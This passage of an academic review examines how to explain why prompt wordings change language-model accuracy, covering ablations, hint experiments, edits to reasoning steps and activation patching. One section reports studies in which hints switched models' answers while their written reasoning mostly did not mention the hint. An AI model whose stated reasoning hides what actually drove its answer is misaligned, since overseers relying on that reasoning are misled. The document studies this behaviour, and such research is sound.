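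The explanations are just as fluent when the instruction fails. For Date Understanding, the model again ranked clarity first but recommended avoiding urgency, which it had recommended for MultiArith. The resulting instruction lowered accuracy on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that biased estimates may explain this failure. If so, a reader can't tell a good estimate from a bad one by how convincing the explanation sounds.

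Wang and colleagues are right that an estimate near zero doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. But for guidance on such features they turn to the language model's explanations, which add no measurements. A real explanation of why clarity helps would make a prediction that could fail. For example, if clear instructions help because the model misreads vague ones, most of the errors they correct should be misreadings. Wang and colleagues report no test of this kind.

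In Galeras, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues similarly set out to learn "not only what but also why" code models perform as they do, but their results are average differences between prompts. In the later CausalSE paper, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues write that the effect of an intervention "embodies the explanation". Their own introduction suggests otherwise. It cites the philosophers Cartwright and Bunge for the view that causation must rest on mechanisms, which Bunge defines as processes by which one state or event brings about another. Its table of causal questions also places "Why?" with counterfactuals, one level above the interventions that the paper studies and the "What if?" question that an ATE answers.

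Reber and colleagues use "explainability" in a more modest sense that is easier to defend. They define the explainability of a reward model as the average effect of an attribute, such as helpfulness, on its score. A developer can use this effect to learn what the score responds to, but it does not describe how the model computes the score.

### Ruling out explanations without access to the weights

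Average effects are more useful for ruling out explanations of a model's answers than for finding them. Researchers can run a prompt experiment if they can send text and read the reply, which is all the access many companies allow. They change the wording and observe the result, so they don't have to rely on the model's explanation of its answer.

Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked MedGemma-27b, a medical model that reads images and text, to sort 17,184 small images of bowel tissue into nine types. Asking for a probability for each of the nine types, instead of a ranked top three, lowered accuracy by 14.8 points (95% interval, 13.5 to 15.9) on images from one source and by 13.4 points (12.0 to 14.8) on images from another medical centre.

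The number of probabilities requested can't account for most of the accuracy lost with the nine-type prompt. That prompt also ended with a sentence that forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer, so Sinhal and colleagues wrote a third prompt that asked for all nine probabilities without that sentence. Accuracy was about 19 points higher without the sentence on both sets of images. When neither prompt included it, asking for nine types instead of three changed accuracy by −0.1 points (−3.0 to 2.8) on one set and −2.1 (−4.9 to 0.7) on the other, so listing nine types may still lower accuracy slightly.

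They also ruled out unreadable replies as an explanation. With the nine-type prompt, the model gave no usable probabilities for almost 8% of images, usually because it gave every type a zero. The losses above come only from images on which both prompts produced a usable answer, and counting the failures as errors made the loss larger. The size of the loss also did not depend only on how weak the model was, since two equally accurate models differed five- to sevenfold in how much they lost.

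This experiment tests the prompt with and without one sentence, which is about as close as prompts alone can get to isolating a cause. But the sentence forbids three things at once, and the experiment doesn't show which of them matters or what the sentence changes inside the model.

Another case shows that the mechanism can be uncertain even when the numbers are clear. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 difficult mathematics problems. It scored 88.7% with a plain step-by-step prompt, 80.7% with detailed instructions in prose, and 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. Of the 36.2-point loss, 8.0 points came with the more detailed instructions and 28.2 with the change in format. The paper attributes the second part to the difficulty of reasoning and writing valid JSON at the same time. Sinhal and colleagues, summarizing this work, attribute a loss of 36.2 points to truncation,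 which means that replies ran out of space. The three accuracies are consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

Records of what the replies contained help to choose between such accounts. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in text over repeated passes instead of strictly from left to right, on 247 GSM8K questions. The model got 77.7% right when the prompt asked only for a closing sentence with the answer, and 45.7% when the prompt also forbade reasoning. The scoring program could extract an answer from every reply it checked under both prompts, so extraction can't be the mediator. Reasoning appeared in 96.4% of replies under the first prompt and in none under the second, so it is a strong candidate. However, the median reply length also fell, from 277 tokens to 4.

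### Editing what the question contains

An experimenter can test why an instruction helps by changing the questions as well as the instruction. Suppose "Check the units" raises accuracy by 6 points, and the proposed reason is that many questions mix metres with feet. The experimenter can convert every length to metres and measure the instruction's effect again. If the effect falls to 1 point, 5 of the 6 points depended on the mixed units. If it stays at 6, the proposed reason is wrong.

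Such edits have to change one concept and leave the rest alone, which is difficult, and Reber and colleagues' double rewriting is meant to address this. They also warn that adding an attribute to texts that lack it may have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it. An experimenter who only converts mixed units to metres therefore hasn't tested the effect of adding mixed units to a simple question.

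Adding a cue is easier than removing a concept. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) added hints that pointed to an answer other than the model's first. One hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours that answer. Another put the answer in metadata, and a third marked it with black squares, after examples in which the squares marked the right option. The table shows on how many of 2,376 science questions the model switched to the hinted answer, and how often a second model judged that the written reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint.

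| Hint | Gemma 3 4B: switched | Of these, unacknowledged | Llama 3.2 3B: switched | Of these, unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,427 | 1,181 | 161 | 158 |
| Metadata | 2,282 | 2,272 | 160 | 160 |
| Black squares | 69 | 69 | 95 | 95 |

The same sentence about a professor changed 60% of one model's answers and 7% of the other's. An explanation such as "models defer to experts" would have to account for that difference.

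### Whether written reasoning reports what influenced an answer

The table suggests that reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for these experiments. Gemma's reasoning left out the professor's influence in 83% of the answers that the hint had switched, and Llama's in 98%. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, left it out in 55 of 84 cases (65%) on another set of science questions.

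The judge was often wrong about individual cases, but its two kinds of error nearly cancel in the totals. When Zaman and Srivastava checked 100 cases by hand, they found that the judge had detected only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and that only 36% of those it reported were real. If the same error rates applied to Gemma's 1,427 switched answers, the share without an acknowledgement would be about 80% instead of 83%.

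Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than a sham. When they sampled many replies to the same question, the chance that at least one of 16 acknowledged the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma. Extra samples made little difference for the smaller models when the hint was metadata or black squares.

They also used mediation analysis to check whether the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. The treatment is the hint, the mediator is the written reasoning, and the outcome is the probability the model assigns to the hinted answer. To measure the direct effect, they showed the model the hinted question with the reasoning it had written without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they showed it the original question with the reasoning it had written under the hint. Creating these combinations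 only requires pasting text, whereas a drug trial could rarely create similar ones.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning helped determine the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. In some cases the direct effect was larger, so much of the hint's influence did not pass through the written reasoning.

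This supports Zaman and Srivastava's point that a factor may still be involved when the reasoning doesn't mention it. It is less reassuring for someone who reads the reasoning to learn why the model answered as it did, because the text can pass on an influence that the reader can't see. Readers also have trouble telling how the written steps depend on one another. When people were asked to judge this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), only 29% of their answers were right.

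### Editing the steps that an instruction asks for

Many prompts tell a model to fill in a checklist or write out intermediate steps before it answers. If accuracy improves, the obvious explanation is that the model uses those steps. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this explanation with 12 open models on four tasks in which the steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model marks each item of a grading rubric as true or false, and the grade is calculated by addition.

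The researchers had the model write its steps and an answer. They then edited the steps, kept the question the same, and asked for the answer again. A model that relies on its steps should change its answer to match the edited ones. In fact-checking, the answer matched the steps before the edit in about 72% of cases, and both before and after it in about 49%. The gap between these two shares was about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks.

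In the clearest result for prompt research, asking the model to write a database query before checking a statement against a table raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%. But the answer agreed with both the original and the edited query in only about 22% of cases, so in most cases the model was not answering by following its query. Perhaps writing the query helps by drawing the model's attention to the right columns.

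These gaps are harder to interpret for two reasons. Some models may try to follow the steps but get the final calculation wrong, and most of the gap disappeared when an external tool did that calculation. A model may also have good reason to ignore an edit. If it can see a short computer program and someone has inserted a false value into its trace of that program, it should work from the program instead. The largest gap is of this kind, with Qwen3-235B falling from 74% to 16% on predicting what a program returns. But good judgement alone would lead models to accept corrections more readily than errors, and Somov and colleagues mostly found the reverse. That comparison is slightly uneven, because the corrections come from cases where the model's own steps had been wrong.

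### Intervening on activations

The most direct evidence about causes inside a model comes from changing its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. In activation patching, researchers run two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. This is mediation analysis with an internal state as the mediator.

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) swapped activations between prompts that differed in a single instruction word, using three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, both prompts list mango and iron, but one asks for the fruit and the other asks for the metal. The researchers replaced the activations at the word "fruit" with those from the word "metal", one layer at a time. In the early layers, this often switched the answer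 from mango to iron. Beyond a certain layer, which depended on the model and the task, it almost never did. As a control, they swapped activations at words that were the same in both prompts, and no answers changed.

By that layer, then, the model has already extracted the information it uses from the instruction word. An average of scores could not show this. But the tasks are artificial, with one-word answers and no written reasoning, so the result may not extend to instructions like "Let's think step by step".

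Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether instructions and worked examples act through the same parts of a model. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. For each head, they recorded its average output under a working instruction, inserted that output into a run where unrelated text replaced the instruction, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then added up the outputs of the 20 most effective heads and inserted the sum into runs with no instruction. Accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

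When Davidson and colleagues repeated the search with worked examples instead of instructions, most of the top 20 heads were different. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment, GPT 5.4 classified messages almost equally well with either a codebook's text or its examples. The models and tasks differ, but Davidson and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from two similar average effects.

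*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) lists tests that a proposed internal mediator should pass. The mediator should appear before the model commits to an answer. Removing it should hurt performance more than removing a comparable signal, and inserting it into a failed run should help more than inserting a random signal. Its effect should also clearly exceed that of the strongest sham intervention. Inserting a pattern, as Davidson and colleagues did, shows that the pattern can produce part of an instruction's effect, but the model might normally rely on something else.

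Explaining an ATE would require comparing two wordings that differ in accuracy, which neither activation study does. A researcher could try patching activations from "Let's think step by step" into a run with "Let's think" and look for the layers where the patch reproduces the 21-point difference on MultiArith. However, the two prompts have different lengths, whereas Pola and Balasubramanian chose instruction words that lined up position by position. The longer prompt's benefit may also come from the hundreds of words the model writes next, each of which changes the activations for the words after it.
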